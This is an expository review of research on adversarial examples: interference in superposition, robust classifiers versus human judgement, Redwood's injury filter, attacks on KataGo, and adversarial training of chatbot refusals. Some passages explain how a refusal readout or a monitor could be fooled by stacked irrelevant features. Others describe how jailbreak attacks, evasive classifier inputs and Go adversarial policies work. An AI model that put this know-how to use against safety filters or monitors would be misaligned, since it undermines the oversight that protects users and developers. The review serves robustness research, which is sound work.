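In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training often does not reduce crowding. They were testing the prediction that it would do so everywhere if crowding makes networks fragile.

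They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring error. For each dictionary entry i, they calculated pᵢ, its share of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because rarely used features take up little of the network's capacity. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the features must overlap. On toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

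Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some networks and lowered it in others. In small networks trained to distinguish two classes of image, the number rose to as much as twice its starting value. With ten classes it fell by up to 60%, most of all in the early layers. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many, and the gains were larger in wider versions of the network. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity gains features that help it resist attacks, whereas one with little spare capacity has to lose some.

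This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability. It may still be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's findings, because their ResNet18 had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and Bereska's group would also expect a loss of features on a task that hard. The toy models were deliberately given only 20 units for 100 features.

The count of effective features also leaves out the angles between features, which the interference account needs. It measures only how evenly a network spreads its activity over them. A wide network can add features without crowding any, as long as F stays below the number of neurons. Even a crowded network could become more robust by moving its overlaps to where they do little damage, which would fit the dip that Gorton and Lewis saw when features formed opposite pairs. So adversarial training does not always work by reducing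 superposition, and a count of features is a poor guide to a network's fragility. Interference could still be one of several causes.

### Cleaner neurons than expected

Much of the original case for superposition came from single neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described such neurons as a general obstacle to understanding networks, citing one in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Work from late 2026 suggests that these neurons are much rarer than researchers had thought.

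In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata retracted some of the standard evidence, including a circuit he had helped to find. The essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, is about individual neurons. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He concedes that the figures depend on what counts as a single job and on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations.

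Cammarata's evidence from images is more relevant to adversarial examples. When he retrained Inception v1 with modern changes to its design, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions learned coarser concepts, with a single neuron for many kinds of car, for example, rather than combining unrelated concepts to save room. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that both share. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

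A second study, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), examined how neurons affect a language model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model is active both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

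These findings weaken one argument for superposition but don't rule out interference between directions. A language model's layers pass activations along a shared channel called the residual stream. Each neuron reads from the stream and adds a multiple of its own vector back to it. A layer usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' vectors must overlap even if each neuron has only one function. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because compression is more necessary in the stream and partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise.

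The new studies also describe networks on ordinary inputs, while attackers look for combinations that ordinary inputs never produce. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They infer that the strong activations account for most of the model's performance. However, an interference attack would work by lining up many weak activations that normally cancel. The experiment cannot show whether this is possible, because its text was not chosen to line them up.

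The result also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word piece fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts do not test Cammarata's figure of 90%, since a model can need many neurons that each have one job.

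The interference account is less plausible for image networks. If small versions of Inception v1 merge related concepts instead of packing in unrelated ones, an attacker has fewer unrelated features to exploit. And if a car front excites a cat neuron because car fronts and cats both contain a V shape, the neuron is responding to a real resemblance, which fits the features reading better. Attacking the retrained Inception v1 would be a good test. If superposition was the main cause of the original's fragility, and the cleaner neurons mean that superposition is gone, the new version should be much harder to fool.

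Features may not even act as directions whose effects add up. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it. He also found two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. Neither result fits the formula for interference, in which doubling a nudge doubles its effect and the effects of two nudges add. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation, so the results may not apply to the directions a model uses on ordinary text. But attackers also optimise, so a real attack could exploit such effects without the overlaps that the formula describes.

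### A sound concept with a faulty readout

If interference explains adversarial examples, the perturbation contains traces of features that are useful for other purposes and affect the target only because of how the network stores them. In the two earlier explanations, it contains either a pattern that predicts the wrong label (features) or nothing useful (bugs). Gorton and Lewis think interference also explains why networks can learn from wrongly labelled images.

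The line between interference and features is not perfectly sharp. Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the input as a feature, so a target's readout, including its interference, can itself be a useful non-robust feature. In practice, the two problems need different remedies. Training on data that break the link between texture and label would fix the shape and texture classifier, but it would not by itself remove an overlap that exists because the network has too few dimensions to keep its features separate.

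None of the experiments described here tested a learned value. They used synthetic numbers, image classes and ordinary language tasks, so anything the account implies about values is a prediction.

Suppose a chatbot has learned the concept "harmful" just as its developers intended. It represents the concept as a direction in its activations, and refuses when the readout along that direction exceeds 0.3. A dangerous request activates the concept at 0.6. But the direction also overlaps by −0.05 with each of 100 features for such things as legal phrasing, tables and medieval history. If the request also activates each of these features at 0.1, the readout falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and the chatbot answers. If the overlaps were positive, a similar mixture of irrelevant material could make it refuse a harmless request. In both cases the chatbot has learned the right value, and its developers would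 find nothing wrong with the concept if they tested it on ordinary requests.

Under interference, the part of the model that reads the concept would receive the wrong number, and so would a monitor that read the same direction. This differs from what Zhao and colleagues found in chat models, where plainly worded harmful requests still looked harmful inside the model and the failure came later. A better monitor might estimate all the active features together and subtract the interference. But an attacker can choose the conditions, and Gorton and Lewis point out that the mathematics behind such methods guarantees accurate recovery only under random conditions, and then only with high probability.

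A second model would help only if it stored its features differently. The results on transfer suggest that a model trained on similar data might have many of the same overlaps, even if it was trained separately. More examples of harmful requests would not necessarily help either, unless they led the network to store the concept with less overlap. Adversarial training might help, since it reduced the overlaps in the toy models.

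Researchers could test the prediction by measuring the overlaps first. If interference is the cause, they should be able to use the features that overlap most with a value's direction to predict which irrelevant material will disturb it, and removing those overlaps should make the attack fail. The directions that control refusal in chat models would be a good place to start. Text may be harder to attack in this way than pictures, because an attacker cannot change 100 features independently. Each added word changes many of them at once, and some of those changes will push the readout away from the attacker's target.

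## Robust image classifiers compared with human judgement

Adversarial training protects a model against small changes to its input, whether the errors it removes come from non-robust features, bugs or interference. Some researchers hoped that a model that had no adversarial examples would also draw the boundaries between its categories where people do. Early experiments with digits and animals encouraged this hope. Later experiments showed that robust models can still classify pictures differently from people, even when people largely agree with one another about them.

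### Attacks that change the digit

Mądry and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits against attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. It labelled 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. They also tested it against attacks that limited the Euclidean length of the whole change. Its accuracy held up well even at a length of 4.5, and they judged changes of length 4 large enough to mislead people.

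In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis took the altered digits as an example of what success would look like. In some of them, the attack had deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Attacks on ordinary networks produce something like noise, so he inferred that this network was recognizing the same digits as people. He noted that some meaningless specks remained and did not consider the problem solved.

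Much smaller changes, which don't look like any particular digit, also fool this network. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked it with a wider range of methods, including some that need no gradients. A change of length 1.4 or less was enough to fool it on half of the digits, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary network and more than 5 in the original tests of the robust network. When the attack could change a pixel by any amount but had to change as few pixels as possible, the median was four pixels for the robust network and nine for the ordinary one. The robust network also gave confident labels to patterns of noise.

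The way the network had become robust explains much of this. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of these had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes

max(0, αx − β)

where x is the brightness of one pixel and α and β are constants. The output stays at zero until x passes a threshold, so a change of 0.3 to a dark enough pixel has no effect at all. This works well on handwritten digits because most pixels are completely black or completely white. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rounded every pixel to black or white before passing it to an ordinary network, and the result was about as robust as the adversarially trained one. Rotating a digit by 20° before the attack defeated both.

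The thresholds probably also misled the original gradient search. A pixel below the threshold has a gradient of zero, so the search can't detect that a larger change there would matter. The altered 9s and 8s are therefore only the errors that one kind of search found, and other errors were closer to the original images. The network had learned to resist changes that were small by one measure, but much of that resistance had little to do with the shapes of digits.

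### Pictures that people misread too

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) provide better evidence in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, because they asked people what they saw. They took photographs from nine animal categories and used networks to compute changes that would alter the label. They then showed each changed photograph for a fifth of a second to people recruited online, who picked one of the nine categories.

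The most effective network had been trained against image changes of Euclidean length up to 3, and the researchers focused on changes of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of length 30 do not affect what people report, and changes computed from an ordinary network had very little effect. Changes computed from the robust network made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same limit, had no effect.

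This is impressive because the changes were ten times larger than any in the network's training. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a network's answers will make sense to people for changes that large. Davis took the result as a clue that better methods could eventually remove adversarial errors.

A length of 30 is not as small as it sounds, however. Two of the same researchers had pointed out a year earlier, in a study of monkey neurons, that an attacker allowed a length of more than about 20 can fool people by pasting in an object. On average, a change of length 30 is enough to replace about 5% of a picture with a piece of another, or a 52-by-52-pixel square in a 224-by-224 picture. It is unsurprising that some change of this size alters what people see. It is more interesting that the robust network could find such changes without any data on how people respond to them, while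 the ordinary network could not.

The match was also incomplete. People needed changes about twice as large as a robust network did to be misled equally often, so the network's boundaries tend to lie closer to the original photograph than people's do. Gaziv and colleagues say that the networks may sometimes point to changes that people do not notice. They also started with changes that alter the network's answer and tested whether these alter people's answers too, but did not look for changes that would affect people and not the network.

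### Sensitivity in the visual cortex

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether biological vision is as stable as people assume. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They could not compute gradients through a brain, so they trained a network to predict each site's response and attacked the network. They showed the resulting pictures to the monkey, used its responses to improve the network, and repeated this over six days.

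To compare neurons with artificial units, they divided the largest change in response that an attack achieved by the normal variation in response across unaltered pictures:

sensitivity = average over pictures of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

The neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive to adversarial changes in an image as units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The gap with the adversarially trained networks may be wider than measured, because an attack that relies on an imperfect model of the neurons probably misses the images that would disrupt them most.

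With changes of length 10, the researchers could make a site fire at 310 spikes per second on average for pictures from a category it normally responded to weakly, compared with 216 for the category it normally responded to most strongly. The altered pictures did not usually look like they belonged to that second category. With changes of length 1, people could barely tell altered pictures from originals (51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%), but the neurons still responded to them differently.

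Perception nevertheless seems stable. Guo and colleagues suggest either that it is less stable than it seems, or that the brain corrects the errors of single sites by combining signals from many of them. The experiment did not measure what the monkey recognised, so it can't show which explanation is right. It also compares only how much a robust network and a brain respond to a small change. The two could be equally sensitive and still place the boundary between dogs and cats differently.

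### Human-like vision as a route to robustness

The converse hope is that a model with more human-like vision would become robust as a result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes that people can interpret. They built a classifier that receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with random noise and shifts, loosely imitating eye movements. It also combines predictions from several of its layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves the earlier layers' predictions closer to "dog".

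When an attack on this model starts from a blank image and targets "cat", it produces an image with cat-like features. The researchers reported that, without adversarial training, the model had about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

These figures fell sharply under stronger attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the released code and measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the standard attack. They suspected that gradient-based attacks were missing the model's weaknesses. Its random noise made the loss erratic, and its unusual rule for combining layers produced unhelpful gradients. They therefore replaced the rule with a plain average, attacked that version, and used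 the altered images against the original model. They also averaged each gradient over up to 100 random draws and took more attack steps. Accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

Fort in turn found a bug in an earlier version of the attackers' report, which had allowed changes up to ten times too large. The corrected figures come from 100 test pictures and a smaller model than the one that produced the 72% figure, but the drop is far too large for either fact to explain.

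Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients do not prove that a model is robust, even though many robust models have them. The original hypothesis could still be true, because only some of the changes that their stronger attack found were interpretable. But it would be hard to use, because checking whether attacks on a model typically look meaningful requires finding the strongest attacks first, and doing that already measures the model's robustness.

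A broader comparison also found only a loose link between human-like vision and robustness. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) attacked 118 models at budgets of up to 1/255 and compared their robustness with their scores on 106 benchmarks. The benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from primate brains, compare its behaviour with people's, or test it on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. The average brain score explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness, a correlation of about 0.36. The average behaviour score explained 7.1% at the smallest budget and had no significant relationship with robustness at the others.

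Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, and the best of these mostly concern texture and shape. They include brain responses to natural textures and the tendency to classify an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else. This fits the shape and texture example, in which a classifier that relied on shape alone withstood the attack far better. Many of the behavioural benchmarks, however, correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets.

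The largest budget in this study was only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues also left out seven models with a first stage that imitates the primate visual cortex, because the attack software would not run on them. Earlier work had presented such models as evidence that brain-like vision brings robustness. Hoak's group suspects that hidden gradients had inflated those results, but the study did not test this because it excluded the models.

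### Pictures on which robust models disagree

Good classifiers and people mostly give the same answers on ordinary photographs, so a high score on these is weak evidence that they draw the same boundaries between categories. A more demanding test is to search for pictures on which two models disagree and ask people which model is right. When researchers did this with small pictures in 2020, people tended to agree with an adversarially trained model over an ordinary one. When both models were robust, the search often produced pictures in which people couldn't recognise anything.

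Reznik, Lapid and colleagues solved this problem in 2026, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce, which kept the results object-like. The generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the search adjusted 130 of them, including two that set the mixture of two categories. For classifiers f and g and categories A and B, it minimised

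−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x)

This quantity is small only when classifier f is confident that image x shows class A and classifier g is confident that it shows class B. The search did not use gradients, so hidden gradients could not distort its results.

The researchers chose four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained at a budget of 4/255, which makes six classifier pairs. They also chose eight categories, such as lion, golden retriever and race car, which make 56 ordered category pairs. For each combination of classifier pair and category pair, they kept the three most divisive pictures, or 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two categories and reporting how sure they were, so ten people judged each picture.

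| Who or what predicts a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures aimed at it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures aimed at two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers, on all pictures (mean) | 67.3% |
| Another single person, on all pictures (mean) | 81.3% |

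Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the four classifiers matched it only 45.3–54.5% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Pictures that confused everyone therefore do not explain the low agreement. When people said they were certain, the classifiers matched their answers 48.0–52.6% of the time, while the majority answer of the other viewers matched more than 92% of the time. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks, the older of the two designs in the study, had a weak positive relationship with human judgement, and the two transformers had no significant one.

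Among the 17 further classifiers, the more robust ones also did not agree with people more. Accuracy under a standard attack ranged from 39% to 61%, and agreement did not correlate significantly with robustness, size or ordinary accuracy. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a modest link, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

### What choosing such pictures does to the result

The figure near 50% should be interpreted cautiously because the study's design partly determines it. The two classifiers in each pair give opposite answers to every picture, and people choose between those answers, so each choice agrees with exactly one classifier. The four scores must therefore average about 50% whichever answers people choose.

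The design does not fix how agreement with people is divided among the classifiers. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose preferences matched one classifier's, and that classifier scored 85.5–87.9% on the pictures aimed at it. In the real experiment, none of the four classifiers stood out, so none had boundaries close enough to people's to keep agreeing with them on pictures chosen to produce disagreement. The test is severe because a model that shared people's boundaries would pass it however extensive the search for disagreements.

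The results do not show how often such errors occur, because the researchers ran 2,688 searches and kept the most extreme results. A model that classifies nearly every picture correctly could still fail on pictures selected this way. The pictures are also mixtures of two categories, and people could not answer "neither". Even the 67.3% agreement for the additional classifiers was measured on unusually divisive pictures.

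The search favours errors peculiar to one model. A pattern that pushes both classifiers towards "lion" is useless when one of them must output "race car", so the search must rely on patterns that affect the two differently. This explains why agreement with people rises from about 50% to about 70% when a classifier classifies pictures aimed at others. The method would also miss any error that all robust classifiers share, because that error would produce no disagreement and so no picture.

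Nobody searched for pictures that would mislead a particular person, and such a search might reveal that people have weaknesses of their own. The fairest comparison is therefore between the 17 further classifiers and individual people, since no search targeted either. The gap is 14 percentage points, so these models differ from people more than people differ from one another.

The results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. An attack on one robust network can use every feature the network associates with dogs, and people evidently associate many of the same features with dogs. A search for images that two networks classify differently has to use features the networks do not share. Adversarial training thus seems to give networks more of the features that people use, but not the same boundaries between categories.

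### Boundaries far from the training cases

Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its label unchanged within the perturbation budget around each training picture, but does not directly constrain its labels elsewhere. For the four classifiers that Reznik's group attacked, a budget of 4/255 for each pixel value allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 6.1. Typical photographs are about 130 apart, so nearly all of the path between two of them lies outside both budgets. The labels there depend on the network's design, its data and chance differences in training. Robust networks can therefore meet the same standard near the photographs and still give confident, opposite answers further away.

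Robustness in a learned value would probably have the same limit. Suppose developers train a model on thousands of labelled plans to judge whether a plan is good for the user, and also train it to give the same verdict when someone rewords a plan. The model may become very hard to fool by rewording. But if they then use it to choose among plans unlike any in its training, that robustness is little evidence that its verdicts are right. Two such models could pass every test and still disagree about a new plan that most people would judge the same way.

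The results on digits also show that a network's apparent robustness can depend on how changes to the image are measured. A network that withstood a change of 0.3 to every pixel failed when an attacker altered four pixels completely. Developers who defend a value against rewording may likewise leave it vulnerable to other changes, such as a false claim about who is asking.

One practical response is to train several models and ask people to judge the cases where the models disagree. In Reznik's study, the 17 further classifiers agreed only 67.2% of the time, so comparing them would have flagged many of the doubtful pictures. But this method would miss any error that the models share, and it requires people who can judge the case. A commenter on Davis's essay objects that asking people about arbitrary situations is slow and expensive, and that human judgement may have adversarial examples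 too.

Another response is to change what the model learns. Schott and colleagues trained a separate model of what each digit looks like and chose the digit whose model best accounted for the picture. When pictures were altered just enough to fool this classifier, they often looked to people like something between two digits, and the median number of pixels an attacker had to alter rose from 4 to 22. When a picture resembled no digit, the classifier spread its confidence evenly over all ten. It would be useful for a model that judges plans to be similarly unsure about unfamiliar ones, because developers could then refer those plans to people instead of relying on a confident guess. So far the approach loses a lot of accuracy on harder tasks, and a preliminary version classified only 54% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Reznik and colleagues think similar models might place the boundaries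 between categories more as people do, but nobody has yet tested this on ImageNet.

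## Adversarial training of a text filter and of Go programs

The image experiments relied on a perturbation budget, but there is no such budget for judging whether a story contains harm or who is winning a board game. An attacker may write any sentence or play any legal move, and someone has to check that each apparent failure is real. Researchers have therefore measured robustness partly by how much time or computation it takes to find a failure.

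### Filtering injuries out of stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to keep injuries out of computer-written stories. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. The classifier had to reject the fourth sentence if it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or made an earlier injury worse. Illness and death also counted. The researchers chose a simple rule so that people without special training could recognise a failure, and they treated every injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

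The researchers began with 166,210 labelled passages and then attacked the classifier in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but received a low injury score. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how far they would lower it. The tool used gradients, as attacks on images do, but a person made sure that the passage still contained an injury. After each round the researchers retrained the classifier, replacing ordinary passages with attacks so that the total stayed the same. Attacks made up about 11% of the final training set.

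Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Passages that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so training removed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

Ordinary performance did not change. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 passages. Because the original classifier missed only two, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Both classifiers rejected any sentence with an injury score above roughly 0.2%, a threshold so strict that they also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could generate another sentence.

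Later that year, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the original announcement "too positive". A researcher using the tool had needed only about 40 minutes to write a passage that the classifier scored at 0.10%, even though it described a man's eyes exploding and him dying instantly. The rest of the sentence was an irrelevant quotation, tuned word by word to lower the score. Like the altered panda, the passage was clear to a person.

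The reassessment attributes the weak result partly to the classifier, which was small (304 million parameters) and had not properly learned the attacks it was shown. It rated more than 99% of held-out passages from the third round as less than 50% likely to be injurious, although people had judged most such passages injurious. Redwood Research also suspects that much of the measured gain came from recognising the contractors' style. Contractors often reused a simple trick, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. Most of the passages were also borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones.

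Both explanations could be true at once because the threshold was so low. To reject a passage, the classifier only had to raise its score from 0.1% to 0.3%. It could do that by scoring odd phrasing slightly higher, without getting any better at recognising injuries.

### A winning position that isn't

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. It then searches ahead, and more "visits" per move mean a deeper search. It learned by playing against itself, so training pushed down the average error

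E[L(v(s), z)], with positions s drawn from its own games

where v(s) is the estimated chance of winning from position s and z is the result. An opponent can't edit the board as an attacker edits pixels. But it can steer towards positions that rarely arise when the program plays itself, and errors there barely affect the average.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see its parameters. After training with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won 97% of games against a version using 4,096 search visits per move, which is stronger than any human player. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%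 for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The opponent's strategy doesn't depend on an unlikely sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Even though the opponent loses to amateurs, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without further training.

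The ring was the second weakness that Wang and colleagues found. When KataGo played without search, their first opponent beat it by tricking it into ending the game too early. After they added a rule to prevent this, that opponent lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then trained a new opponent against the repaired program, and this opponent found the ring.

### Three defences against the ring

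KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after more training that opponent won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. They assessed robustness without a perturbation budget, asking whether a program makes game-losing mistakes that a person would avoid, how much computation it takes to train an opponent that beats it, and whether extra search corrects its errors.

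For their first new defence, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Their other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large groups.

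They then trained fresh attackers against each defended program:

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, a different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
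| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some form of the ring. Another attacker, trained against the December 2023 version, won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated strategy in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

The defences partly worked. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and training it further did not help. In the arms race, KataGo usually learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained against. But over the whole arms race, finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from.

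*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes another attempt, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It evaluated rings more accurately and lost to the original attacker much less often in 720 games that began with a ring already on the board. This is encouraging, but KataGo's own defence also stopped the original attacker, then failed against a newly trained one.

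### Patches or lack of capacity

One explanation of these failures is that adversarial training protects a model only against the attacks used in training. *Position* (2025), a paper on mathematically certified defences, describes the whole field as a cycle in which each defence counters a particular attack and seldom resists a different one. The rival explanation is that the models were too small or were trained on too little data. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats this as a serious possibility even for Go, noting that KataGo is known to struggle with positions that need careful counting.

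The two explanations can be told apart by how a model handles familiar and new attacks. A model that lacks capacity should do badly even on the attacks in its training set, and a larger model trained on the same attacks should also resist new kinds better. A patched model should do well on attacks like those it was shown and badly on others, and extra size should help little. "Too little data" could fit either explanation, because more examples of the same kinds of attack would help a model that had not yet learned them, while a patched model needs examples of new kinds.

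By this test, the injury classifier mainly lacked capacity or was badly trained, because it never learned its own training attacks. It is therefore weak evidence about what successful adversarial training can do. The Go programs are better evidence for patching, because they learned to beat the attackers they had trained against but then lost to variations that Tseng and colleagues say are no harder for a person to handle. A much larger network might still generalise better, and the researchers do not rule that out.

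In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained spam classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters to resist an automatic search for misleading text at the end of a message. When the attack instead placed the text 90% of the way through the message, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept much less. When it placed the text at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably, although the researchers ran that test only once for each model. Increasing size thus seems to extend robustness to a wider range of attacks, but that range still has a limit. At any given size, doubling the computation spent on the search helped the attacker more than doubling the training helped the defender, but this advantage shrank as models grew.

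Adversarial training also protects unevenly against unseen kinds of attack. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) took a model that reads a text and chooses among listed options, trained it on some families of attack, and compared it with a copy trained on the same number of unaltered examples. Misleading sentences of an unseen kind succeeded 33% of the time against the copy and 3% against the adversarially trained model. For unseen kinds of character edit, the rates were 25% and 20%, even though the training had included some character edits. A typical unseen attack succeeded 5% of the time against the adversarially trained model, but an attacker who could try 34 of them on each text and keep the best succeeded 58% of the time. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a text-message filter on one kind of character insertion. On similar edits, it came within 2.3 percentage points of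 a filter trained on all the attacks, but it was 19.8 points behind when attackers substituted look-alike letters.

Chatbots that have learned to refuse dangerous requests show the same unevenness. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending language model against each other, mostly on readable prompts. The success rate of new attacks with readable prompts then fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for one method and from 48.8% to 10.0% for another. The defence also carried over, but less well, to a different kind of attack that uses gradients to search for strings of text. The success rate of those attacks fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

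### More kinds of attack

If adversarial training protects a model only against inputs similar to the attacks used in training, a defender should do better with more varied attacks than with stronger ones. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) make this argument formally in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Adversarial training can fail because the search misses the worst input near a training example, or because the examples don't represent the requests people make. They argue that existing methods address the first error and neglect the second, and that this is why a model can resist an elaborate attack but still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense.

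Their remedy uses a language model that can work backwards from a harmful answer to many different prompts that might produce it. They then apply ordinary adversarial training to those prompts. If the loss never exceeds M, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by at most η on average (measured by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap), then

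|real worst-case loss − worst-case loss on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mη

The bound is more useful the smaller η is, but nobody can measure η for all the harmful requests people might make. The experiment is more informative about patching. Hu and colleagues kept the chat models and the number of training updates the same as in standard adversarial training, changed only the data, and got considerably better robustness, so a lack of capacity can't explain the difference. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about attacks on a model's internal activations, where training against varied changes in behaviour worked better than making one kind of attack stronger.

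*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a contrary result. The method adjusts a small set of a chat model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. After training only on plainly worded harmful requests, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% after training on three families of attack. Perhaps the model could already distinguish harmful requests, as the models studied by Zhao and colleagues could, and only needed a stronger link from that distinction to refusal. If so, it didn't have to learn a new boundary from examples, whereas the injury classifier did. But high average scores on known families of attack are weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a fresh search for attacks on the defended model, which the Go programs failed to do.

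A clearer test would be to train models of several sizes, vary the number of training examples separately from the number of kinds of attack, and then search for new attacks on each model. Patching would be the better explanation if new attacks became hard to find only as the number of kinds grew, and capacity would be the better explanation if increasing model size alone made them hard to find.

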